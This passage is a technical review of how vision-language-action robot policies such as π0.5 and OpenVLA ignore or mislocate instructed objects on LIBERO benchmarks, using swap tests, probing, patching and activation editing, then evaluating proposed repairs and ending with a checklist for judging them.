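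Two explanations fit these results. The policy may infer the position from the scene and ignore the name, which is the vision shortcut. Or it may associate each name with a position, such as "cream cheese" with the centre.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used five swaps to distinguish policies that follow the scene from policies that go to a location remembered for the object's name. Suppose the soup is the usual target and stands in the corner. The tester asks for the cream cheese, which stood at the centre in the demonstrations for that command but now stands somewhere else. A policy that follows the scene goes to the corner, one that uses the remembered location goes to the centre, and one that follows the instruction goes to the cream cheese. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

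| Policy | Episodes | Usual item's place | Requested item's place in training | Requested item | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three policies acted on the scene regardless of the instruction. The π policies mostly responded to the instruction, but by going to a memorized location, which Zhang and colleagues call an instruction shortcut. Only π0.5 closed its gripper on the requested item, and it did so twice. For this test, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA were trained only on the Object suite, while the π policies were trained on all four suites. The difference in training data could have contributed to the contrast, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Xie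 and Alanwar's version of OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites, also ignored requests for other items.

This changes how to read earlier swap results. Each item shares its place with four of the other nine. If the newly requested item has the same memorized place as the usual item, a policy that looks up places by name will deliver the usual item, and the tester will record a vision shortcut. With the new item drawn at random, this would happen in 4 of 9 cases, or 44%. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0 completed the original task in 45.0% of episodes where the instruction named a different object. The match may be a coincidence, and checking it would mean comparing the two items' memorized places in each of the ten tasks. A swap can also make a policy look better than it is, because a policy that only looks up places by name will pass if the requested item is at its memorized place.

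The paper's larger claim is that π0.5 can locate the named object but the instruction shortcut overrides this ability. To test it, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested item and another item and kept the original instruction. The part of the network that produces movements can use the instruction directly or through the image-processing parts, which have already combined the image with the words. In two of the five scenes, the swap put the requested item at the suite's other usual target position, where the arm might go from memory. Excluding the times it closed on the item there, π0.5 first closed on the moved item in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route increased it to 64. Including those cases, the counts are 43, 6 and 104. With the direct route blocked in the original scenes, π0.5 still closed on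 the right item in 199 of 200 episodes.

So π0.5 made some use of the object's actual position in these scenes, and the direct route interfered with this. "Override" is still a strong word, because the arm missed the item in 96 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked and every close on the item counted. The claim also doesn't extend to π0, which closed on the moved item only when the route through the image was blocked. This happened in 31 episodes, all in the two scenes where memory could explain it.

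The vision-shortcut account still describes OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA in the Object suite, and it may describe π0.5 elsewhere. In LIBERO-CF's Spatial scenes, some instructions ask for a ramekin that was never a target in the Spatial demonstrations, so π0.5 could not have learned from them where to reach for it. In four of those tasks, it first closed on the ramekin in at most 2% of episodes. It could also have treated the new instruction as a familiar one, since every Spatial instruction ends with "place it on the plate". Both shortcuts arise because the scene, the object's name and its place always agree in training, so a policy can rely on any of them.

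A scene that guards against both therefore needs several plausible targets, each placed far from its position in training. A small move is not enough, because a policy can correct a small error once its gripper is close. In Goal scenes with one object moved, π0.5 first closed its gripper on that object in every episode when the move was under 20 cm, in 55% at 20–30 cm and in 24% beyond 30 cm. For π0 the figures were 42.5%, 0% and 0%. A tester should move objects by more than 30 cm where the table allows it, and put another object in the old place, so that a policy that repeats its trained motion picks up the wrong object.

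## Tracing where the instruction is lost inside the policy

When a tester asks for the butter and the arm delivers the soup, the mistake alone doesn't reveal its cause. The name "butter" may never have reached the part of the network that produces movements, or it may have reached that part but had less influence than the familiar scene. The policy may also have associated the name with the wrong thing, as π0 did when it reached for the place where an item had stood in training.

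Separating these causes requires access to the network's weights and a lot of work. Someone who only needs to know whether a policy follows instructions can stop at the swap test. Looking inside the network mainly helps developers choose a repair, because retraining a policy on the word "butter" won't help if the network already encodes the word correctly.

Monitoring a working robot for ignored instructions may not require looking inside the policy. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, changed the instruction partway through 285 episodes with OpenVLA, which followed the change in 35% of them. They trained one classifier on the policy's internal activity and another on only the image and the instruction. Given one episode in which OpenVLA followed the change and one in which it didn't, the first classifier told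 them apart 88% of the time and the second 87%.

### Comparing two predicted movements

The cheapest check doesn't move the robot at all. The tester gives the policy one camera image with two different instructions and compares the predicted bursts of movement. Both runs must start from the same random numbers. If a burst has $H$ steps of $C$ numbers each (seven for LIBERO's arm), the difference is

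$$D = \frac{1}{HC}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(a^{\text{new}}_{h,c} - a^{\text{old}}_{h,c}\big)^2.$$

If $D$ is zero, changing the instruction had no effect at that moment. The tester should repeat the check at several points in an episode, including the start, when the arm's position doesn't yet show which object it is heading for.

A large $D$ shows that the movement changed, but not whether it changed correctly. Suppose the soup is on the left and the butter is on the right. $D$ would be the same whether the new instruction shifted the predicted movement two centimetres to the right or two centimetres upward. To measure direction, the tester needs a reference movement $a^*$ towards the butter, for example from a scripted controller. The quantity $\lVert a^{\text{old}}-a^*\rVert - \lVert a^{\text{new}}-a^*\rVert$ is positive if the new instruction brought the prediction closer to $a^*$.

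Jiang and colleagues extended the comparison to the network's intermediate layers. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a movement. They applied the policy's own output stage to every layer. For each of their four policies, they took one successful episode from the Object suite and reran every decision with altered instructions, without executing the resulting movements.

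Unrelated sentences, most of which asked for nothing the scene could supply, generally changed the predictions most. Requests for another visible item came next, although these policies usually still went for the original one. Names of absent objects changed the predictions least. This ordering could be specific to the task, because there was only one episode per policy. The readouts from early layers are also hard to interpret as movements, because training fits the output stage only to the last layer.

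### What a probe can recover

A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover a fact from a network's internal activity. Jiang and colleagues used probes to test whether the activity inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 still identified the requested item. They used 60 combinations of scene and request from LIBERO and 36 from their real scenes. They averaged the activity at the instruction's tokens for each combination, then trained a linear classifier to name the item from these averages. Its accuracy on held-out combinations was close to 100%, both before and after the policies had learned the robot tasks.

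This rules out a complete loss of the name, but it is an easy test to pass. The requests differ only in the item's name, and the probe reads the tokens that contain it, so a network that only passed the word along would give the same result. Probing the part that generates movements would be more informative. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that a classifier could identify the goal with up to 76.4% accuracy from π0.5's vision-language model and up to 66.4% from its movement generator. Some of the goal information evidently reaches the movement generator, though the classifier could also have picked it up from what the arm was already doing.

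Negation is the clearest case of a policy encoding a word without using it. Srivastava and Aqlan told OpenVLA not to do one of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite. It did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 episodes and completed no task in the other 25. A probe could detect the word "not" perfectly at layer 4 and with 76% accuracy at layer 28. Yet a second probe, trained to read the goal, gave the forbidden task a probability of at least 0.73 through layer 28. None of the ten training instructions contains a negation, so OpenVLA had no chance to learn what "not" requires. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, π0.5 similarly completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes when told "do not" followed by the task.

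Jiang and colleagues also compared how prominent the name and the scene were in the activity at the instruction's tokens. They split this activity into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain, and how much only the requested item could. After training on the robot tasks, the scene's share rose and the item's share fell in all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from the second onward.

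That is what one would expect if the scene outweighs the name, but it only describes how the activity is arranged, and they don't claim that it causes the failures. A useful control would be a policy that was trained on varied layouts and targets and does go to the named object. If its components shift towards the scene just as much, the shift can't explain why π0.5 fetches the wrong item.

### Why attention is a poor measure of influence

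Most of these policies are transformers, in which each token collects information from others through attention. Jiang and colleagues estimated how much of the information collected by the movement generator comes from the instruction, weighting each token by both the attention it received and the size of its contribution. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6–27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 9.7% in the real scenes. The corresponding shares in GR00T N1.7 were 18.5–23.4%, about 12% and 13.5%.

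These shares don't predict how much the instruction matters. On plain RoboTwin scenes, where the instruction's share was under 2%, an unrelated sentence lowered π0.5's success rate by about 24 points. On LIBERO's Long suite, the share was far higher, but the same kind of sentence lowered success by only 14 points. The share is also nearly constant across LIBERO, even though π0.5 follows swapped instructions reliably on the Goal suite but seldom on the Object suite.

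Looking at where attention falls is not enough to find where the instruction is lost. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the request changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the item's name stays on the tomato sauce, and the robot still grasps it. This is one example, and the attention may be a by-product of whatever determined the grasp. *VLA-Trace* measured how often the most attended image patch lay on the robot or a relevant object during the Long tasks. The figure was 96% for OpenVLA and only 63% for π0.5, but π0.5 succeeded in 93.5% of episodes and OpenVLA in 58.0%.

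### Blocking the routes from words to movements

Blocking a connection and running the robot gives better evidence of the connection's influence. Zhang and colleagues' tests of memorised places showed that the instruction can reach π0.5's movements directly or through the images. *VLA-Trace* blocked each route alone and both together, in all layers, and ran 200 episodes per suite. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent.

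| Blocked route | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| From text to movement | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Between images and text | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Both of these | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| From images to movement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The Goal column is the most useful because only the instruction identifies the task there. π0.5 did just as well when the movement generator had no direct access to the text, so the instruction must have reached it through image tokens that already contained information from the text. When the images and text could no longer exchange information, success fell to about the 10% that a policy can reach without language.

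*VLA-Trace* concludes that the route from images to movements dominates π0.5 and limits the role of language. The dominance is well supported, but the limit on language doesn't follow, because on Goal this same route carried the instruction. The attention shares above therefore understate the instruction's influence, since they count everything that passes through an image token as coming from the image.

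The Long column shows that blocking a route can lower success by disrupting the policy, not just by withholding information. Blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success to zero, but blocking the direct route from the text as well raised it to 71.5%. Closing a second route cannot give the policy more information, so the zero must reflect disruption, probably because the movement generator had never received text that hadn't been combined with the images.

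With both routes blocked, the text cannot affect the movements, so the success rate should be close to that of an ordinary blank-instruction test. It is within three points of what Fang and colleagues measured for π0.5 without an instruction, except on Object, where it is lower.

OpenVLA scored zero in every suite when it had to generate movements without access to the text. *VLA-Trace* interprets this as evidence that OpenVLA depends on language as well as vision. But a policy can learn the task in Object from the images alone, so the missing instruction can't fully explain the zero there. The block covered the entire prompt, including the fixed words around the instruction, and OpenVLA may need those positions for other purposes.

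### Patching one layer at a time

Patching tries to find the layer at which the instruction takes effect. The researcher runs the policy once with the original instruction and once with an altered one, saving the activity from both. A third run uses the altered instruction, except that one layer receives the saved activity from the original. If $M$ is the error of the predicted movement, the effect of layer $\ell$ is

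$$M(\text{altered, with layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - M(\text{altered}).$$

Activation patching needs a separate run for every layer. Attribution patching takes less compute because it estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the error.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied both methods to the movement generators of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of the Long tasks and altered the instructions in five ways: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions, names of absent objects and an empty string. As measured by the method that needs less computation, reversing a direction ("left" to "right") had the largest effects in the early layers of both policies. Naming an absent object affected GR00T N1.7 little more than a synonym did, consistent with the small changes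 Jiang and colleagues found for such objects.

The approximation closely matched actual patching for GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.95 across layers and alterations, but for π0.5 the correlation was 0.09. For reversed directions in π0.5, the approximation gave an effect slightly above zero in several layers where actual patching gave a strongly negative one. Any account of where π0.5 processes an instruction should therefore rest on actual patching, which Wulff and Cangelosi ran only on selected layers. The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret. By Wulff and Cangelosi's formula, a negative value means that restoring the original activity reduced the error, but they discuss negative values as cases where the altered instruction may have helped.

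A more basic limitation is that the error is always measured against the original demonstration. If "left plate" is changed to "right plate", a policy that follows the instruction should depart from that demonstration, so a large error is a good sign, but it is a bad sign if a word was only replaced with a synonym. The paper acknowledges that its results show influence, not correct interpretation. It also compares alterations on different sets of tasks, since only instructions that contain a direction can have it reversed.

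### Why the studies disagree about empty instructions

Wulff and Cangelosi report that both policies react strongly to an empty instruction. In their discussion, though, they say π0.5's internal activity is stable even then, and cite *Not All Features Are Created Equal* as finding that such policies are effectively vision-only.

The success rates in the current version of that paper don't fit this summary. "Vision-only" is a fair description of OpenVLA-OFT on Object, but of few other results in the paper. Without an instruction, π0.5 nearly always failed on Goal, and its success rate fell from 91.0% to 55.0% on Spatial and from 86.4% to 56.6% on Long. GR00T N1.5's success rate fell from 93% to 70% on Object and from 97% to zero on Goal.

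Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. The overall pattern of internal activity can stay much the same while the predicted movement changes, and a changed movement may not make the robot fail. Wulff and Cangelosi also took all their data from Long, where π0.5 still completes most episodes without an instruction. A similar study on Goal might give quite different results.

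### Injecting the activity of another task

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, researchers recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task. They then gave it a different scene and instruction, and overwrote the activity in two layers of its movement generator with the recording at every step of the episode. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the movements resembled the recorded task more than the requested one. They conclude that the policy stores each task as a motor programme tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

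They repeated the experiment on a real arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. Injection made the arm perform the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. Without injection, the arm never did so in 49 trials. When they moved the object 10–15 cm and used injection, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

This is weaker support for the conclusion than it appears. The injection overwrites the last two of 18 layers, so it discards nearly everything the network has computed from the new scene. When the researchers also reused the recording's random numbers in simulation, π0.5 reproduced the recorded movement exactly. The injection is therefore close to playing back a recording, which would go to the old position whatever the policy has learned. Without injection, the real arm went to the object's new position.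 A better test for memorised places is to move the object and leave the network alone, as Zhang and colleagues did.

The injected activity was also unlike anything the policy normally produces. At one of the two layers, only 0.4% of it fell within the range that covered 95% of ordinary activity, or 9.1% when the ordinary sample included the recorded tasks. The researchers respond that after a random change of the same size, 45.5% of 200 episodes resembled the recorded task, about what chance would give. This shows that the content of the injection mattered, but not that π0.5 would ever enter such a state by itself.

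The same paper infers from another test that π0.5 doesn't use an object's name to decide where to go. Changing the name in a fixed scene made no significant difference to the gripper's final position. But every Object task ends at the basket, so the gripper should finish in roughly the same place whichever item it fetched. The position of the first grasp would have been a much better measure.

### Editing the goal

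A smaller edit can show which activity is enough to select a task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* replaced Goal instructions with meaningless filler of the same length, and π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. Adding one fixed pattern of activity for that task to an early layer of the vision-language model raised this to 113 of 150. A random pattern of the same size gave 6 successes, and another task's pattern gave 2. With the real instruction, π0.5 succeeded 139 times. The chosen task's pattern therefore carried most of what the policy needed to choose among these tasks.

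In OpenVLA, the place where an edit works changes with depth. Srivastava and Aqlan patched 159 images with activity from a different Goal instruction and measured how far the first number of the movement shifted towards the other task. Patching the instruction's tokens produced 94% of the full shift at layer 8 but only 18% from layer 16 onward. By then most of the effect had moved to the last token of the prompt. They went on to run the robot with several kinds of edit:

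| Edit | Layer | Episodes redirected to the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern added at the instruction's tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed patterns, or a single patch before the movement begins | 12–20 | 0 of 158 |
| Patch at every token of the movement | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patch at every token of the movement | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The second row shows why a tester should run the robot after an edit. A single patch at layer 16 looked successful when measured by the first number of the movement alone, where it produced 95% of the shift, but it produced at most 4% in the next five. OpenVLA generates these numbers one after another, and it could still use the unedited instruction when generating the later ones.

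The two studies found different results on closely related policies. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the edit had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, with 8 successes in 30 episodes against 6 with filler alone. OpenVLA-OFT produces the whole movement in one pass and lets images and text influence each other, which may spread the goal over more tokens. The researchers also tried layers 4 and 12 rather than layer 8, which had worked for OpenVLA, and ran only three episodes per task.

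Both studies edited the goal mostly in scenes where the policy already chooses its task from the instruction. Nobody has reported the equivalent experiment for the soup and the butter. To run it, a tester would ask for the butter in the soup scene, move the butter from where it sat in training, and strengthen the pattern for "butter" in the early layers. If the arm then went to the butter, the name had been present but too weak to direct the arm. If it went to the butter's old position, the policy had tied the name to a place. If it still fetched the soup, the edit might have been in the wrong layer, so the tester would first need to confirm on Goal that the same kind of edit can redirect the policy.

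## Judging whether a repair made the policy follow instructions

Suppose a developer modifies a policy, and it no longer delivers the soup when someone asks for the butter. The arm may now fetch the butter, or it may just have become clumsy. To find out, a tester runs the same instructions from the same starting states before and after the change and compares three numbers:

- Faithful success, on the instructed task, should rise.
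- Biased success, on the original task, should fall.
- Success under the original instructions should hold steady.

Loosening a screw in the gripper would also lower biased success, so a fall in that number means little by itself.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance, the repair that Fang and colleagues propose, leaves the policy's weights alone and adjusts its output. The system predicts one burst of movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

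$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

Setting $\omega$ to 1 gives the ordinary policy, and larger values give the instruction more weight.

In this example, the soup is on the left and the butter is on the right. Without an instruction, the policy moves the arm 3 cm left (−3). When asked for the butter, it moves the arm 1 cm left (−1). The instruction shifts the movement 2 cm towards the butter, but the arm still moves towards the soup. Multiplying that shift by $\omega = 3$ gives $-3 + 3 \times 2 = +3$, so the arm moves towards the butter. With $\omega = 1.5$, the result is $-3 + 1.5 \times 2 = 0$, and the arm stays between the two items, which would lower biased success without raising faithful success.

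Guidance can only enlarge an effect that the instruction already has. If the two predictions are identical, no value of $\omega$ will separate them. If the word "butter" makes the arm move towards the place where the butter stood in training, guidance strengthens that tendency too. A tester should therefore try the policy with the requested item in a new place before concluding that the repair worked.

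Too much guidance can also worsen ordinary movements. When Zhan and colleagues, who use the same formula, raised their equivalent of $\omega$ from 1.25 to 3, π0's success under ordinary instructions fell from 92.5% to 82.0%, while π0.5's fell only from 97.4% to 96.5%.

The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy with its text removed or from a separate vision-only policy. The table shows results with the separate policy on LIBERO-CF, the set of swapped tasks in LIBERO's scenes. Fang and colleagues set $\omega$ to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the others. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

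| Policy | Faithful success | Biased success | Neither task, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% | 21.0% → 56.9% |
| π0 | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% | 45.4% → 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% | 25.9% → 42.1% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% → 17.1% | 39.3% → 31.1% | 46.9% → 51.8% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, biased success fell by 37.6 points but faithful success rose by only 1.7, so most of the change came from episodes that now complete neither task. The arm still touched the original object in 65.4% of episodes, down from 83.6%, but completed the original task in only 41.0%. It often reached the original object without finishing the task, which suggests that the repair disrupted the policy more than it improved instruction following.

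The repair partly improved how well π0.5 followed instructions. Its success rate on the requested task rose by 8.5 percentage points, about a third as much as its biased success fell, and it touched the named object in 46.3% of episodes, up from 30.8%. π0 also touched the named object more often (37.3%, up from 28.8%) but completed hardly any more of the requested tasks.

π0 also shows why the language following rate can't replace the three numbers. Counting only the original and requested tasks, its rate rises from 18% to 29%, almost entirely because it completes the original task less often.

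Blanking the instruction in the same policy, which requires no training, raised faithful success for π0.5 to 16.8%, a smaller gain than with the separate policy. For X-VLA, it raised faithful success to 19.5%, more than the separate policy did, but also raised biased success to 42.6%.

In simulation, Fang and colleagues don't report how guidance affects the original instructions, but on the real robot they do. Across six scenes, guidance with a separate vision-only policy raised π0.5's success by 17.2 points and the share of trials in which it went for the right object by 9.4 points. These averages include each scene's usual task. The trial counts for four of the scenes, which involve drinks, household objects, cups and corn cans, allow a separate count:

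| Result on the real arm | π0.5 | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the requested alternative | 31 of 80 | 45 of 80 |
| Completed the usual task instead | 19 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Completed the usual task when asked for it | 34 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

All three measures improved, although eight alternative instructions are a small sample. The arm went for the right object in 60 trials, up from 51. Successes rose by 14 while correct choices rose by only nine, so at least five of the extra successes came from handling the right object better, perhaps because the arm wavered less between targets. With three identical cups, it still picked up the middle one in 10 of the 20 trials that asked for the left or right one.

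The extra prediction raised the computing time for each burst from about 80 to 133 milliseconds and nearly doubled the memory the system needed.

### Failing more often under impossible commands

Zhang and colleagues propose Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration (IGAR) for ICBench, the benchmark of commands that contradict the scene. A transformer often gives a large share of its attention to a few tokens, known as attention sinks, whatever they contain. IGAR identifies these tokens by their unusually large activity. In selected parts of the network, it cuts the attention given to text tokens that are sinks to 60% of its former level and divides the removed 40% among the other text tokens.

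In the paper's formulas, IGAR moves attention only from some text tokens to others. Text's total share of attention stays the same at the point where IGAR intervenes, even though the paper presents the method as a correction for the dominance of images over words. π0 also received a different version of the procedure, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the other two policies.

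On the Goal suite, IGAR cut the average completion rate for the original task across the four kinds of contradiction from 85% to 42% for π0, from 96% to 65% for OpenVLA-OFT, and only from 93% to 90% for π0.5. Under valid instructions, the three policies' scores on Goal changed by at most 1.2 points, so the drops didn't come from a general loss of skill. The largest loss under valid instructions was four points, for π0.5 on the Object suite.

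These results cover two of the three numbers but not faithful success, because a robot can't complete an impossible task. A policy that failed whenever it was given an unfamiliar word would produce the same pattern, including the hovering on the real arm. Running IGAR with true adjectives, paraphrases and feasible swaps would show whether the policy had become better at following instructions or only more easily disrupted by unfamiliar wording.

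### What should happen after "do something"?

Zhan and colleagues call their version of guidance Residual Affordance Steering. They count it as a gain that π0's average success under the instruction "Do something" rose from 26.3% to 62.5%. The results for each suite show where the gain came from:

| π0 told to "do something" | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 29.2% | 43.4% | 2.2% | 30.2% |
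| After | 79.0% | 96.2% | 5.4% | 69.4% |

Success rose sharply where the picture largely identifies the task, but stayed below the 10% ceiling on Goal, where it doesn't. The robot had become better at doing the usual task without a meaningful command. ICBench treats completing the usual task under an invalid command as a sign that the policy ignores language, so by that standard this change would count as a worse result.

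The paper's limitations section warns that a robot using the method may hesitate or stay still after a command like "do something". Its results show the opposite, since π0 completed the usual task more than twice as often with the method as without it.

The right reading depends on what the robot is for. If a packing line has only one job, a robot saves time by carrying on when a speech recogniser garbles the request. In a kitchen where people ask for different things, the same behaviour can bring someone the wrong dish. Carrying on is risky even on the packing line, because the garbled word might have been "stop". Developers should therefore decide before the test what the robot ought to do with each kind of input.

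Zhan and colleagues came closest to testing a different task when they trained π0.5 on eight of Goal's ten tasks, then briefly on a few demonstrations of the other two. After 10, 100 and 1,000 steps of this extra training, the ordinary version succeeded in 27%, 31% and 91% of episodes, and the steered version in 17%, 29% and 98%, so steering made no consistent difference. Training on many paraphrases of each instruction helped more, with success rates of 28%, 42% and 97%, but two tasks are too few for a general conclusion.

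### Rewarding movements that reveal the instruction

*LangForce* changes the training objective. It starts from a ratio that Bayes' rule lets one write in two ways:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid o, l)}{p(a \mid o)} = \log p(l \mid o, a) - \log p(l \mid o).$$

The ratio is large when a movement makes the instruction much easier to guess than the picture alone does. For example, if ten tasks are possible, reaching for the stove reveals a lot about which instruction was given. The ratio is near zero if the picture already makes it clear that the task involves the soup, because reaching for the soup then adds no information.

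To estimate both sides, the method adds 64 trainable tokens to the input and runs the network twice. Each token can use only what comes before it. Placed before the instruction, the new tokens carry information from the image alone, and placed after it, they carry information from both. The second arrangement produces the robot's movements. Training minimises

$$0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{both}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} - 0.1\,R,$$

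where the first two terms measure the mismatch with the operator's movements in each arrangement, and $R$ is the estimated ratio.

However, the estimate departs from the derivation. It measures how well the network predicts the instruction from the image and the new tokens in the first arrangement. Those tokens are computed from the image, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The formula doesn't explain why the method should work, so only its results support it. The comparison below uses an ordinary policy built on the same vision-language model as the baseline.

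| Test | Ordinary policy | *LangForce* | What a gain mainly shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% | General success in unfamiliar images |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% | General success, perhaps some use of language |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 99.4% | Choice among trained tasks |
| Real arm, one block of a trained colour | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | Handling, perhaps choice of colour |
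| Real arm, one red block (untrained colour) | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 | Generalisation to a new colour |
| Real arm, four vegetables | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 | Choice among trained objects, and handling |

Results on individual RoboCasa tasks suggest that much of the new policy's gain is general improvement rather than better instruction following. At putting a bottle in a cabinet, the new policy scored 26 points more than the ordinary one but about the same as the vision-only one. Language seems to matter on the four tasks that start with an object on a plate, where the ordinary policy averaged 58.5% and the vision-only one 42.0%, but the new policy's average was the same as the ordinary one's. The new policy did improve on the four placemat tasks, averaging 48.0%, compared with 38.0% for the ordinary policy and 32.5% for the vision-only one.

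On Goal, which a policy can pass by label lookup, the ordinary policy already scored close to the maximum. The vegetable test leaves more room for improvement. The team recorded 100 demonstrations of each vegetable in the same scene, so the policy had learned several tasks there. But we can't tell from the success rate alone whether the ordinary policy went for the wrong vegetable or dropped the right one. None of these tests gives the policy a new task in a scene where it was trained on only one and counts how often it does the old task instead, so the effect on biased success is unknown.

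### Retraining on other tasks in the same scene

The most direct remedy is to demonstrate the missing tasks. Hou and Zhao did this for π0.5 with scripted demonstrations of new tasks in LIBERO's scenes.

| Tasks in training | Tasks in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same 1 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 1 original, 5 new | The 5 new | 0% | 28% |
| 40 original, the same 5 new | The 5 new | 0% | 4% |
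| 16 new | The same 16 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 40 original, the same 16 new | The 16 new | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% score doesn't measure whether the policy follows language, because a policy trained on one task can perform it whatever the user asks for. Hou and Zhao attribute the score to memorisation. Requesting the scene's original task again would show whether the policy had only switched from always performing that task to always performing the new one.

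When they added the 40 original tasks, success on the five new ones fell from 28% to 4%, a drop they call dilution. But both runs lasted 200,000 steps, with about 300 demonstrations in the smaller run and 2,000 in the larger, so the larger run trained on each demonstration about a seventh as often. Repeating it with more weight on the new tasks would show whether the problem was too little training on those tasks or a conflict between tasks.

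The 16-task run failed even on the tasks in its training data, so it had a more basic learning problem than ignoring instructions. The version trained on all 56 tasks failed by the standard above, because it completed 20.4% of LangGap's full set of new tasks, compared with 21.4% before, while its success on the original tasks dropped from 93.8% to 85.5%.

π0.5 learned to choose among objects when it trained on InstructMove's varied scenes, so Hou and Zhao go too far in reading these results as evidence of a fundamental limit of current policies.

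A few extra demonstrations can also help on a real arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and zero, one or two of each alternative. In 40 trials, ten on each of four alternative tasks, it succeeded 3, 8 and 22 times without guidance and 8, 20 and 30 times with it. When the policy had one demonstration of each alternative, adding a second helped about as much as adding guidance, and doing both worked best. With no demonstrations of the alternatives, all eight successes with guidance came from one task, placing a cup on a plate, which fits the rule that guidance can't supply a missing skill.

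### Creating new labels for old recordings

New demonstrations are expensive, so some researchers reuse existing recordings. *CAST* (2025) adds counterfactual labels to robot data and compares the resulting policy with an otherwise identical one trained on the original labels. This separates the effect of the labels from the effect of a different network.

The ordinary policy in *CAST* could follow "move between the rows of chairs" just by avoiding collisions, but it struggled to find a named object. In manipulation, when distractors made the task ambiguous, it often wavered between two plausible actions, such as putting an object in a pot or on a cloth. The policy trained with counterfactual labels succeeded about twice as often in those ambiguous scenes, which are the right place to look for a gain in instruction following. Anyone quoting this result should give both success rates, because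 a doubling could be a rise from 1% to 2% or from 45% to 90%.

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) pairs a recorded movement with the wrong instruction to create an example of what not to do. The wrong instruction is moderately similar to the right one, because a very different instruction is too easy to reject and a very similar one may still fit the movement. For example, the first movement towards a bowl can belong to several tasks. One network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and a second learns to tell the operator's movements from the policy's. Their combined scores are the reward for offline reinforcement learning, which improves a policy using only stored recordings.

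The policy still imitates only the original demonstrations, but training gives more weight to movements with higher reward. The table shows π0.5's success under the task changes in LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 55% | 10% | 17% | 17% | 25% |
| Offline reinforcement learning without wrong pairs | 60% | 22% | 29% | 14% | 31% |
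| Full method | 63% | 26% | 46% | 29% | 41% |

About six points of the 16-point average gain appear without any mismatched pairs, so only the other ten can count as evidence for the relabelling. With 100 trials per figure, the margin of error on a difference is about 13 points, so the four-point increase on Object could be chance, but the 17-point increase on Goal probably isn't. In the version of the Object suite where the benchmark moved the objects, success rose from 19% to 49% without the mismatched pairs and to 51% with them.

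Kondoh and colleagues also report gains on a real robot, for example from 60% to 85% at putting dishes in a rack. In those tests they varied the object's position and orientation but not the instruction, so the gains concern robustness. In their tests of changed tasks, they measured faithful success but not how often the robot did the original task.

### A checklist for a claimed repair

1. Look for feasible requests that conflict with the scene's usual task. Paraphrases, blank instructions and impossible commands can't replace them.
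2. Compare faithful and biased success before and after the repair, and work out how many episodes now complete neither task.
3. Check success under the original instructions with exactly the same settings, including the same $\omega$.
4. Find a control with the same network, data and amount of training but without the proposed ingredient.
5. See whether the gain appears where a vision-only policy fails. A similar gain where it succeeds points to better handling.
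6. Ask for tasks that the repair's training data didn't include, and move the requested object away from its usual place.
7. For vague or impossible commands, check that the developers chose the desired behaviour before they saw the results.
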